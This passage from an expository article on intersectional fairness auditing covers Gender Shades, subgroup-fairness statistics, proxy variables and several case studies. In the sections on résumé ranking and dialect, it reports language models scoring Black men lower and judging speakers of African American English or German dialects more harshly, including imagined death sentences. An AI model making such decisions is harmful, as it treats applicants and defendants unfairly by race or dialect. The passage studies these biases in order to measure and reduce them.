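Four metrics applied to the loan decisions were highest for the dataset with both kinds of bias, and higher for the additive dataset than for the interaction-only one. When the researchers gradually strengthened either kind of bias on its own, all four metrics rose similarly, so an auditor cannot tell from a score which kind is present. Kanubala and Valera also trained a classifier on each dataset. When additive bias was present, most metrics showed larger disparities in the classifier's predictions than in the original decisions.

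The researchers' conclusion that the metrics are more sensitive to additive discrimination is less secure than their finding that the metrics conflate it with discrimination from the interaction between attributes. A setting of 2.00 for the interaction may not do as much harm as settings of 0.85 and 0.90 for the separate attributes, so the lower scores for the interaction may just reflect a smaller disparity. The researchers also rescaled each metric so that its lowest value across the five datasets became 0 and its highest became 1, which makes a score of zero for the unbiased data nearly automatic.

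Their definition of intersectional discrimination also doesn't match their interaction-only setting. They define it as an interaction with no gap on either attribute alone, which describes the toy classifier of Kearns and colleagues. But their setting changes decisions only for Black women, which also shifts the averages for women and for Black people.

The confusion of the two kinds can be shown without any simulation. One of the metrics, demographic disparity, is 1 minus the lowest selection rate divided by the highest:

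| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Disparity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.67 | 0 |
| Employer 2 | 60% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 0.67 | −20 points |

The metric depends only on the best-off and worst-off groups, but an interaction depends on all four. An auditor can calculate interactions from the same data if it includes every combination. Kanubala and Valera cite a field experiment in Germany by the economist Doris Weichselbaumer, in which employers were less likely to interview applicants with a Turkish name than applicants with a German name, and less likely still if the applicant with a Turkish name wore a headscarf. They treat this as an inseparable interaction of ethnicity and religion. But the experiment included no applicant with a German name and a headscarf, so the headscarf penalty might have been just as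 large for such an applicant.

### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) made the problem widely known in computer science. They tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test collections consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, so they assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and classified them by skin type. The error rates are below, with an added column for what the other three groups would predict if the disadvantages were additive:

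| Program | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women, if additive | Darker women, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.7% | 20.8% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 34.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 18.8% | 34.7% |

All three programs did far worse on darker-skinned women than adding the separate effects of gender and skin color would predict. Face++ is the most striking case, because darker skin made no difference to its error rate for men. An audit of Face++ by gender alone would have found a gap between men and women, but it would have put the error rate for women at about 21%, well above the true rate for lighter-skinned women and well below the rate for darker-skinned women.

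When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This suggests that naming the companies and publishing their results by combination of skin type and gender prompted at least some of the improvements. IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its gender classifier.

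### Language models that rank résumés

More recent studies have examined the use of language models in recruitment. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan, used more than 500 real résumés and more than 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. The researchers gave the résumés names that Americans associate with Black or white men or women. Three language models then converted each document into a list of numbers, and the researchers counted a résumé as selected if its numbers were among the closest to those of a job description.

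The models significantly favoured white names in 85% of the tests and Black names in 9%. They favoured men's names in 52% and women's names in 11%. Among Black names, however, the gender preference was reversed. The models favoured Black women's names over Black men's in 67% of tests, and Black men's over Black women's in 15%. They never favoured Black men's names over white men's.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues asked five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score about 361,000 invented résumés for entry-level jobs. Because the researchers had assigned work experience, education, skills and names at random, any systematic difference in scores between names had to come from the models. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores. With a fixed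 cut-off score for hiring, these differences would change an applicant's chances by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

Men came out ahead overall in the first study and women in the second, but Black men did badly in both. The difference in gender results may come from the task, since one study measured how closely two texts match and the other asked a chatbot for a score. Developers also train chat models to avoid giving offence, which might have changed how the models score women. Neither study tested these explanations or examined a system that an employer was using, and developers have since replaced the models with newer ones.

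Black women fared worst with the face classifiers and Black men with the résumé models, so an auditor cannot know in advance which combination to check. An audit of the résumé models by race alone would have averaged the low scores of Black men with the higher scores of Black women.

Bo, Hu and colleagues trained models to predict crime rates in Bristol's electoral wards. In *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026), they report that checking race and religion separately can miss errors that appear when the two are combined. However, their data describe wards rather than individuals, and a ward with many Black residents and many Muslim residents may have few residents who are both.

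### Kong's objection

In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022), the philosopher Youjin Kong criticises the common view that an algorithm is intersectionally fair if some statistic is equal across all combinations of protected attributes. She argues that intersectionality is a theory about how systems of oppression, such as racism and sexism, work together. In her view, the attributes matter because of what those systems do to the people who have them.

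Kong's main example is face recognition. Its errors are usually explained by the small number of Black women in the training data, and Kong asks why there are so few. The people who collect the pictures may think of white or male faces as typical. They are often poorly paid and risk losing work if they question instructions. The engineers who receive the pictures are mostly white men, who may not notice who is missing. Splitting the results into finer groups doesn't change any of these conditions.

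She also thinks that anyone who demands equal rates must either keep dividing groups until only individuals are left or stop somewhere and be accused of choosing arbitrarily. Some researchers stop at groups large enough for reliable statistics, but a group may be small because of discrimination, as at Hughes Helicopters. Stopping at legally protected attributes is no better in her view, because the law was slow to recognise sexual orientation and gender identity.

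Finally, Kong argues that equal rates are not always fair. By a 2016 estimate, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a US doctorate in philosophy. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in the subject. Admitting a third of each group would let in 10 white men and 1 Black woman, and would leave the subject's makeup much as it is. Kong would consider admitting two or all three of the women. Many people would reject this step even if they accepted the rest of her argument, because it gives individual applicants different chances to correct a wider pattern.

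The best reply to Kong is that rates for combinations of groups are evidence about social structures, whether or not they are a good definition of fairness. Her own argument relies on error rates to show that face recognition fails Black women, and on the count of doctorates to show that philosophy excludes them. Moore lost her case partly because the court left her without usable statistics. The repairs after *Gender Shades* also made the programs more accurate for darker-skinned women, without anyone first reforming the labour market for image collectors.

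Kong grants part of this. She calls equal rates across combinations of groups a step forward but a weak form of fairness, and she wants designers to aim for a stronger form in which algorithms help reduce oppression. She tells researchers who say this is beyond their job that the work is not theirs alone, and that they should work with the communities their systems affect. For example, a team that built a tool for predicting reoffending could ask whether courts should use it to lengthen sentences or to decide who needs help with housing and addiction, a question that comparing error rates cannot answer.

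Understanding the General Motors layoffs requires both kinds of inquiry. A table by race and sex would have shown that nearly every Black woman lost her job while three-quarters of the workforce stayed. But the company laid off everyone by the same rule, date of hire, and the table would not have shown why the Black women had been hired so late. Finding that out required looking at whom the plant had refused to hire before 1970.

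## Can every subgroup be checked?

Auditors cannot reliably check every subgroup, even though they cannot know in advance which combination of attributes a system treats badly. There are too many combinations to list by hand, though search methods can partly solve this problem. No search method can solve the second problem, which is that most of the groups contain too few people to measure how the system treats them.

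### Too many groups and too few people

With n attributes that each take two values, people fall into 2^n groups. Ten attributes give 1,024 groups and twenty give more than a million. Many attributes have more than two values, which makes the number grow faster. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an example for Europe with three two-valued attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities:

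2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups

The count of 2,592 leaves out age and includes only groups that specify every other attribute. If groups may also leave some attributes open, as "Roma women" does, the total rises to 14,039. In an audit of 10,000 people, the 2,592 groups would average fewer than four people each.

Rates measured in small groups are unreliable. Suppose a model makes correct predictions for 15 of the 25 people in a group, an accuracy of 0.60. The standard error, which measures how much that figure would vary from sample to sample, is:

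√(0.60 × 0.40 / 25) ≈ 0.098

A range of 1.64 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy runs from about 0.44 to 0.76, and ranges built this way contain the true accuracy about 90% of the time. The model could be less accurate than a coin toss for this group, or it could be right about three times in four. In a group of one person, the measured accuracy is always 0 or 1.

The size of the groups matters more than their number. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, prove a limit on how far the largest measured gap can understate the true one. The limit grows roughly in proportion to:

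√(log(number of groups) / size of the smallest group)

Going from a thousand groups to a million raises the margin of error by about 40% if the smallest group stays the same size. Shrinking the smallest group from 1,000 people to 10 multiplies the margin by ten. Kim and colleagues conclude that fairness cannot be guaranteed for every subgroup with limited data, and their training method covers only subgroups above a minimum size. They also include every group defined by one attribute, such as all women, because a model that is fair to the large combinations could otherwise be unfair to women as a whole.

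### Groups that no model could satisfy

Even with unlimited data, nobody could reasonably demand parity for every possible subset of people. Suppose a model wrongly rejects ten qualified applicants. Those ten people are a subset with a true positive rate of 0. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that critics could accuse any imperfect model of being unfair to the people it misclassifies. Demographic parity has the same problem, since the applicants an employer rejects are a subset with a selection rate of 0. The employer could satisfy it for every subset only by selecting everyone, selecting no one or holding a lottery.

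The problem with these subsets is that the critic chose them after seeing the results. Kearns and colleagues instead fix a class of rules in advance, each defining a group using only protected attributes. One class contains every combination of attribute values. Another contains linear threshold rules, which give each attribute a weight, add up the weights for each person and include everyone whose total exceeds a cut-off.

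The class has to be simple enough that its rules cannot pick out arbitrary sets of people. The standard measure of a class's complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of people whom the rules can divide into members and non-members in every possible way. If the VC dimension is small compared with the number of people in the data, an auditor can estimate the violation for every group in the class at once, provided that small groups count for less.

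### Size times disparity

The definition therefore combines two numbers for each group g. The first, α(g), is the group's share of the population. The second, β(g), is the difference between the group's selection rate and the overall selection rate. A model is fair to within a tolerance γ if:

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ, for every group g in the class

Suppose an employer selects half of 1,000 applicants but only 20% of a group of 200. Then α is 0.2, β is 0.3 and their product is 0.06. This means the employer would have to select 60 more members of the group, equal to 6% of all applicants, to match the overall rate. With γ = 0.01, no group may be more than ten selections away from parity.

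In the version for false positive rates, α counts only group members who do not have the outcome being predicted, and β is the difference in false positive rates. The model that accepts only Black men and white women scores 0 on race alone and on sex alone, but 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 on each combination of the two.

### Why auditing is as hard as learning

A computer could in principle calculate the product for every group, but this is impractical when there are billions of groups. Kearns and colleagues looked for a shortcut and proved that finding a badly treated group is essentially the same problem as learning to predict the decisions from protected attributes.

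The example shows why. An auditor who knows about the group of 200 can predict that the employer rejected all its members and selected everyone else. The employer actually rejected 160 of the 200 and selected 460 of the other 800, so the prediction is right for 620 people, or 62%. Without knowing about the group, the auditor could do no better than 50%. Conversely, if a rule in the class predicts the decisions better than chance, either the people it picks out or the people it leaves out are a group that the employer treats differently.

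Agnostic learning is the task of finding the best predictor in a fixed class without assuming that any predictor in the class is perfect. Computer scientists had already shown that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always do this, even for combinations of yes-or-no attributes or for linear threshold rules. Because finding an unfairly treated group is equivalent to agnostic learning, no efficient algorithm can always do that either.

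This result concerns the worst case. Ordinary methods such as logistic regression often learn well from real data, and because the equivalence holds for each dataset separately, a method that learns well on a dataset can also audit it. But a badly treated group may exist even if the audit finds none.

### Training a model against an auditor

Kearns and colleagues also use the search to train fairer models. They set up a game between two programs, a Learner that chooses models and an Auditor that chooses groups. A simple version works as follows:

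1. The Learner picks the model with the lowest error.
2. The Auditor looks for the group with the largest violation.
3. The Learner picks a new model that minimises error plus a penalty for unfairness to the groups found so far.
4. The Auditor examines the average of all the models so far and looks for the group that it treats worst.
5. The two programs repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.

The result is a mixture of models, and a model picked at random from the mixture decides each case. If both programs could solve their tasks perfectly, the mixture would approach the lowest error possible within the tolerance γ. The researchers prove that a more complicated version gets close in a reasonable number of rounds, while the simple version is guaranteed to get there only in the long run. They used the simple version in their experiments because each round is faster.

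A perfect solver is not available for either task, so the experiments used linear regression as a substitute. After a first trial on one dataset, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, ran the game on four. They equalised false positive rates across groups defined by linear threshold rules, and compared the results with a method that equalises them for one attribute at a time. "Violation" below is size times disparity for the worst group that the Auditor found:

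| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Violation fell from 0.026 to below 0.005 as error rose from 12% to 16% |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | The single-attribute method did almost as well |
| Adult (income) | 2,021 | 3 | The game had not settled after about 180,000 rounds, but still beat the single-attribute method |
| Student | 396 | 5 | Violation fell to 0 as error rose by about 2 points |

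A violation of 0.026 could mean a gap of 26 percentage points in a group that makes up a tenth of the population. On three of the four datasets, the models that equalised rates for each attribute separately were still much less fair to subgroups than the models from the game. So the problem can arise in real data without anyone intending it.

The Auditor's search is imperfect, so the true violations could be larger than those it found. To check, the researchers reduced the protected attributes in the crime data to two, the percentages of white and Black residents, and tested 400 groups exhaustively. The first model wrongly labelled mostly white communities as violent more often than mostly Black ones, and 61% of the groups had violations above 0.02. By round 7 the bias had reversed, and by round 1,301 no group had a violation above 0.0028. All these figures come from the records used to train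 the models, so they do not show how fair the models would be on new cases.

In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) later compared the Auditor with an exact solver on US Census data from California. Given enough time, an exact solver can prove that it has found the group with the largest violation. Among groups defined by linear threshold rules, the solver consistently found larger violations than the Auditor did, even though it usually ran out of time before finishing. The researchers warn that the Auditor might certify an unfair model as fair.

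For groups defined by combinations of attribute values, the solver found the worst one. One of the datasets has 12 protected attributes and 56 million such groups. Training a fair model took at most 47 constraints on any dataset, because correcting the worst few groups brought the others within the tolerance. On new data, violations were mostly less than 1.5 times the tolerance. So the hardness result does not prevent exact audits of datasets of this size, at least for combinations of attribute values, though the shortage of people in small groups remains a problem.

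### What size weighting costs small groups

Himmelreich and colleagues object that multiplying a disparity by the group's size gives the least protection to the smallest groups. A disparity cannot exceed 1, so with a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never violate the condition, even if the model is wrong about every member and right about everyone else. In a country of 80 million people, such a group could have nearly 800,000 members. The average group in their European example is about 0.04% of the population. Small groups often include people who have historically suffered discrimination, and the researchers argue that the standard of fairness should not be lower for them.

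Their second objection is that the weighting discourages developers from collecting data. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.15 for a group and 0.85 overall, a disparity of 0.7. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the product is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, and the model passes with a tolerance of 0.01. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the product is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the model fails. The paper misprints this figure as 0.014. The example also keeps overall accuracy at 0.85, which is impossible once a fifth of the people have an accuracy of 0.15. With the lower overall accuracy, the product is about 0.11, and the model still fails.

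Himmelreich and colleagues tested this by training models on growing shares of a small group's records. The product rose for every small group they examined in two of the four datasets they describe, and for nearly every one, at least at first, in the other two. When they added records from the whole population instead, the product stayed level or tended to fall.

One reply to that second result is that α in the definition is a group's share of the population, not of the data. A developer can therefore collect extra records from a minority and weight them back to the group's true share, which removes the penalty. The first objection is harder to answer, because collecting more data doesn't change a group's share of the population. Supporters of the definition can say that the product reflects how many people are affected, and that members of tiny groups also belong to larger groups that the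 definition protects. But a system can treat Roma women badly without much affecting the averages for Roma people or for women.

### A minimum standard instead of equality

As an alternative, Himmelreich and colleagues propose setting a minimum performance level, such as an accuracy of 0.7, and checking whether the model reaches it for every group. The result then depends on the sampling range, which can be applied in one of two ways.

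The optimist presumes that the model is fair and rejects it only if the top of some group's range falls below the standard. The pessimist presumes that it is unfair and accepts it only if the bottom of every group's range is above the standard. For the group of 25 people, with a range of 0.44 to 0.76 and a standard of 0.7, the two disagree:

| | Question | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | Is 0.76 below 0.7? | No | The model passes |
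| Pessimist | Is 0.44 above 0.7? | No | The model fails |

With 25 people, the optimist rejects the model only if it is correct for 13 or fewer of them, and the pessimist accepts it only if it is correct for at least 21. For any result from 14 to 20, the two disagree, and the decision depends on where someone chose to place the burden of proof. If the same accuracy of 0.60 came from 2,500 people, the range would be 0.58 to 0.62 and both tests would reject the model.

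Both tests hold every group to the same standard regardless of its share of the population. A developer cannot pass either test by making the model worse for groups that are already well served. However, neither test measures inequality above the minimum, so a model with an accuracy of 0.99 for white men and 0.75 for Black women could pass, given enough data, even though many people would call it unfair.

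The researchers acknowledge that the optimist's test has its own incentive problem, because a developer with little data on a group gets a wide range and is likely to pass. In their experiments on 18 datasets, the highest standard the optimist would accept tended to rise as they added data. But they measured accuracy partly on people whose records they had used to train the models, so this is weak evidence about real audits.

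The pessimist's test rewards developers for collecting data, but it fails when tiny groups have extreme scores. If a model is right about both members of a group of two, the formula gives a standard error of 0, so the test treats the perfect score as certain. A usable version would need a better formula for tiny groups.

The number of groups is also a problem for the optimist. If the model's true accuracy were exactly 0.7 in all 2,592 European groups, the optimist would wrongly reject it for about 5% of them, or 130 groups, even if each group were large. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which widens every range and makes real failures harder to detect. The pessimist does not need this correction, because a model that falls short for some group can pass overall only if that group's test wrongly passes it. That happens at most about 5% of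 the time, however many other groups there are.

### Turning many gaps into one number

A company comparing several models often wants a single fairness score for each. Two groups have only one gap between them, but ten groups have 45 pairwise gaps, and 2,592 groups have more than three million. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) shows that the way an auditor combines these gaps can determine which model looks fairest.

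Consider three models and their true positive rates for four groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Largest gap | Average gap | Pairs with a gap above 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80% | 80% | 80% | 56% | 24 points | 12.0 points | 50% |
| Model Y | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 20 points | 13.3 points | 67% |
| Model Z | 81% | 74% | 68% | 60% | 21 points | 11.5 points | 100% |

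The largest gap between any two groups is smallest in model Y, the average gap is smallest in Z, and X has the fewest pairs with a gap above 5 points. In X, three groups get identical results and one gets much worse results. In Y, the groups fall into two blocks, and in Z, the inequality is spread across all four.

Monnier and colleagues break the calculation into three choices. An auditor can compare the groups with each other or with the overall average. The auditor can then weight the gaps, for example in favour of large groups to reduce noise, or in favour of small and vulnerable groups. Finally, the auditor can add up the gaps, take the largest, or count those above a threshold. Most research on intersectional fairness uses the largest gap, usually without discussing the alternatives.

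The researchers trained seven models on the Adult income data and compared true positive rates across ten groups defined by sex and race. Each model was the fairest by at least one scoring method. One model ranked first when scored by the largest gap between two groups and last when scored by the number of gaps above a threshold. In a simulation with random rates, the rankings from different methods agreed less as the number of groups grew. Correlations between rankings ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 with four groups and from 0.49 to 0.79 with eight.

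They advise choosing the method according to the harm. They suggest counting large gaps between groups for a tool that could lead courts to jail people wrongly, and adding up all the gaps for broad inequality in incomes. This is sensible, but a company that chooses its method after seeing the results can pick the one that favours its model.

### Separating real gaps from noise

Such scores do not account for sampling error in the measured rates. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 70% for each of 100 groups, and an auditor tests it on 25 people from each. The highest and lowest measured accuracies will typically differ by about 45 percentage points by chance. An auditor who reports the largest gap would wrongly conclude that the model is severely unfair.

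*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of each gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. For each group, the auditor calculates a 95% range for the gap between the group and everyone else. If the range includes zero, the group contributes nothing to the score. Otherwise it contributes the distance from zero to the nearer end of the range.

For example, suppose a model's accuracy is 0.60 for a group and 0.80 for the much larger remainder. If the group has 25 people, the simple formula gives a range of about 1 to 39 points for the gap, and the group contributes the lower end, 1 point. With 400 people, the range is about 15 to 25 points, and the group contributes 15.

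The paper also describes SAFER, a training method that mostly ignores gaps too small to distinguish from noise. One test used records of 500 German credit applicants, divided into 32 groups averaging about 16 people each. Almost none of the gaps were statistically significant. With SAFER, the model's prediction loss, a measure of error, was about 0.53, the same as with no fairness constraint. When the researchers switched off the noise threshold, training removed gaps that may not have existed, and the model lost nearly all its predictive power. Its loss rose to about 0.69, which is what a model would score by giving everyone a 50% chance.

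On all five datasets in the study, SAFER had the lowest loss among methods that at least halved the unfairness score. This comparison somewhat favours SAFER, because it was designed to reduce that score. The paper also notes that a real gap in a small group may not reach significance, in which case SAFER does little to correct it. SAFER therefore shares a weakness with size weighting, since a disparity against a group counts for less when an auditor has data on fewer of its members.

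### Choosing groups by context

The computer scientist Angelina Wang responds to the counting problem by arguing that auditors should use context to choose which groups to test, rather than test every combination of attributes. At General Motors, an auditor who knew when the company began hiring Black women would have had reason to examine how a "last hired, first fired" rule affected them. The auditor would have had no similar historical reason to examine most other combinations of attributes in the workforce.

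Testing fewer groups also makes it possible to test smaller ones. Suppose the standard is 0.7 and a group's measured accuracy is 0.60. If only that group is tested, the optimist needs about 65 people in it to reject the model. With the Bonferroni correction, the optimist needs about 160 people in the group when ten groups are tested and about 410 when 2,592 are.

An auditor who tests only the expected groups may miss a new pattern, such as the résumé models' low scores for Black men. The auditor can make this less likely by splitting the data in two, searching one half for badly treated groups, and testing only the worst-treated one on the other half. Because that is a single test, about 65 members of the group in the second half would be enough.

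## Does it help to hide the protected attribute when other data can stand in for it?

Deleting a protected attribute from a model's data seldom stops the model from treating groups differently, because other features, called proxies, carry much of the same information. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of a parole algorithm that leaves out ethnicity but keeps the number of previous offences, which can reflect racial bias in policing. Deleting every proxy may leave no data. Leaving out race can also do harm, since some medical models then underestimate Black patients' risk of disease.

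### How weak clues add up

Suppose 20% of people belong to a group, and three features are each twice as common inside the group as outside it. The odds that a random person belongs are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Each feature the person has doubles the odds:

One feature: 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, a probability of 0.5 / 1.5 = 33%

Three features: 0.25 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2, a probability of 2 / 3 = 67%

Ten features of the same strength would give 99.6%. The multiplication is valid only if the features are independent both inside and outside the group. Real features such as income and postcode overlap, so each new one adds less, but many models use hundreds.

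A model can disadvantage a protected group without inferring who belongs to it. If past managers rejected members of the group more often, features that are more common in the group will predict rejection, and a model trained on those decisions will give lower scores to every applicant who has them. Auditors who lack data on race can use the same correlations to estimate it.

### Race in medical images

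Radiologists widely assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict the race that patients had reported. They measured success by AUC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
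| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.87–0.96 |
| X-rays | 0.91–0.99 |

The researchers could not find which part of the images revealed race. Models usually predicted it almost as well from one ninth of an X-ray as from the whole, and still did better than chance when the images were shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. A hospital therefore can't remove race from an X-ray the way it would delete a race column from a spreadsheet.

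Other researchers think the models rely on a combination of weak clues. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained models on heart ultrasound videos from one hospital system and tested them at another, where the AUC for race was only 0.63 to 0.71. They then built datasets in which most white patients were men and most other patients were women. As the imbalance grew, the AUC for race rose towards 0.84, the models' AUC for recognising sex. Predicting race from a list of patients' other illnesses, without images, gave an AUC of 0.62.

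*RadDiff* (2026) attributes race prediction from chest X-rays largely to non-biological differences, including how staff take the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites earlier work in which the patient's position contributed heavily to the prediction. Equipment is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gichoya and colleagues got similar results with images from a single hospital or a single type of machine.

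It is also unclear how often diagnostic models use this information. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied CheXzero, a chest X-ray model that was not trained to recognise race. A simple classifier applied to its internal features identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while three experienced radiologists barely beat chance on the same 480 X-rays. CheXzero also had larger racial gaps in missed disease than radiologists did. But *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) warns that neither finding proves that a model uses race to make a diagnosis.

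The evidence is mixed. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* cites earlier research which found that models trained to detect a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a model trained on ordinary photographs, which suggests that they had learned little or no racial shortcut. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) found that Alzheimer's models did learn shortcuts based on sex and race when trained on deliberately unbalanced sets of brain scans. The evidence for race was weaker because the data included few Black patients.

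### Proxies among the inputs: the Dutch student grant

Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to look for students who claimed a grant for living away from home but lived with their parents. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), the profile scored each student from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents got higher scores. Staff used the scores to help choose whom to investigate.

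DUO had no data on migration background. In 2024 the national statistics office supplied group totals, which the non-profit Algorithm Audit analysed in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). In 2014, 22% of the grant's recipients had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent came from outside Europe. These students were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk label from the profile.

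Education and distance caused the gap. Students with a non-European background made up 63% of students at the lowest vocational level but 13% of university students. They made up 42% of students who lived within a kilometre of their parents but 11% of those who lived more than 50 kilometres away. Age reduced the gap, because students with a non-European background tended to be older and the profile gave older students lower scores.

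Education level and distance from parents overlapped as clues to a student's background. At the lowest vocational level, students with a non-European background made up 57.5% of those living within a kilometre of their parents and 53.5% of those living far away, so distance added little once education was known. It added more at the other levels.

Staff then widened the gap. Among students labelled high-risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected for a check as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but suggested that work instructions may have contributed, such as a rule that exempted student houses from home visits. In 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

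### A proxy as the target: health costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program did not use race as an input. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the program scored patients by how much it predicted their care would cost. Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally ill white patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

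Suppose a program selects every patient whose predicted cost for next year is above $8,000. A white patient will cost $10,000, and an equally ill Black patient will cost $7,000. Even if the program predicts both costs perfectly, it will select only the white patient. Adding race to the inputs would not help, because the program could learn that Black patients cost less and lower their predicted costs further.

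To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. In the simulation, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then built a version that predicted a combination of cost and active chronic conditions. This version reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

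An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs could have found the original program accurate for both races. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) concludes that an audit should also record who chose the target, what alternatives they considered and why they think the target represents the real goal.

### Proxies in language

A person's written dialect can also stand in for race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English, none of which mentioned the writer's race. They asked the models to describe the writers, match them with jobs and judge them in imaginary criminal trials.

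The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "dirty" and with less prestigious jobs. They convicted 68.7% of defendants who used it, compared with 62.1% of those who used standard English. In imaginary murder trials, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English. When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the newer models gave much more favourable descriptions. Training on human feedback had reduced open prejudice but not prejudice against the dialect.

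An auditor who only changes the stated race in a prompt would miss this bias. Comparing average results for Black and white users could understate it, because many Black Americans write in standard English and their results would narrow the gap.

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) extended this research to German in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*. They compared seven regional dialects with standard German, and every model they tested showed bias against dialect speakers in both its descriptions and its decisions. Unlike in the American English results, telling a model that someone spoke a dialect produced more bias than showing it text in the dialect. Neither study covers models released in 2026.

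### What makes a feature a proxy?

Researchers disagree about what counts as a proxy. Some include any feature that correlates with a protected attribute, while others also consider how the correlation arises and why the feature is useful. Algorithm Audit defines proxies as apparently neutral data that correlate strongly with a sensitive characteristic. An auditor can check the correlation with a simple table, but someone has to decide how strong it must be to count. The definition doesn't distinguish features that harm a group from features that help it. For example, age correlated with migration background in the DUO data, but removing it would probably have widened the gap.

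Kusner and Loftus prefer to trace causes. In the health example, racism limited Black patients' access to treatment, which lowered their costs and therefore their scores. Developers can use a map of these causes to decide where to intervene. Such a map is also the basis for counterfactual fairness, under which a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person's protected attribute been different. But several causal maps can fit the same data, so researchers have to choose between them using experiments or expert knowledge, and experiments can usually change only something simple, such as the name on a patient's file.

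Showing that a protected attribute influences a feature also doesn't settle whether the feature is a legitimate predictor. Migration background may influence which type of school a student attends, and students at that type of school may or may not misuse grants more often. A narrower definition counts a feature as a proxy only if it is useful because it reveals the group. Under that definition, a feature that predicts equally well among people of the same group would not be a proxy.

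Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, devised a test of this kind for age and sex in medical images. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, so a model might simply treat older-looking eyes as diseased. But glaucoma and ageing also change the same part of the eye, so a model that looks only for the disease might still rely on features that resemble age. The test has three steps:

1. Remove the information about age and sex from the model's features, retrain the part that makes the diagnosis, and measure how much accuracy falls.
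2. Pair each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex and nearly the same age, so that age and sex no longer predict who is ill.
3. Repeat the removal on these pairs. If accuracy no longer falls, the model was using age or sex as a shortcut. If it still falls, the disease and the demographic trait share visual signs.

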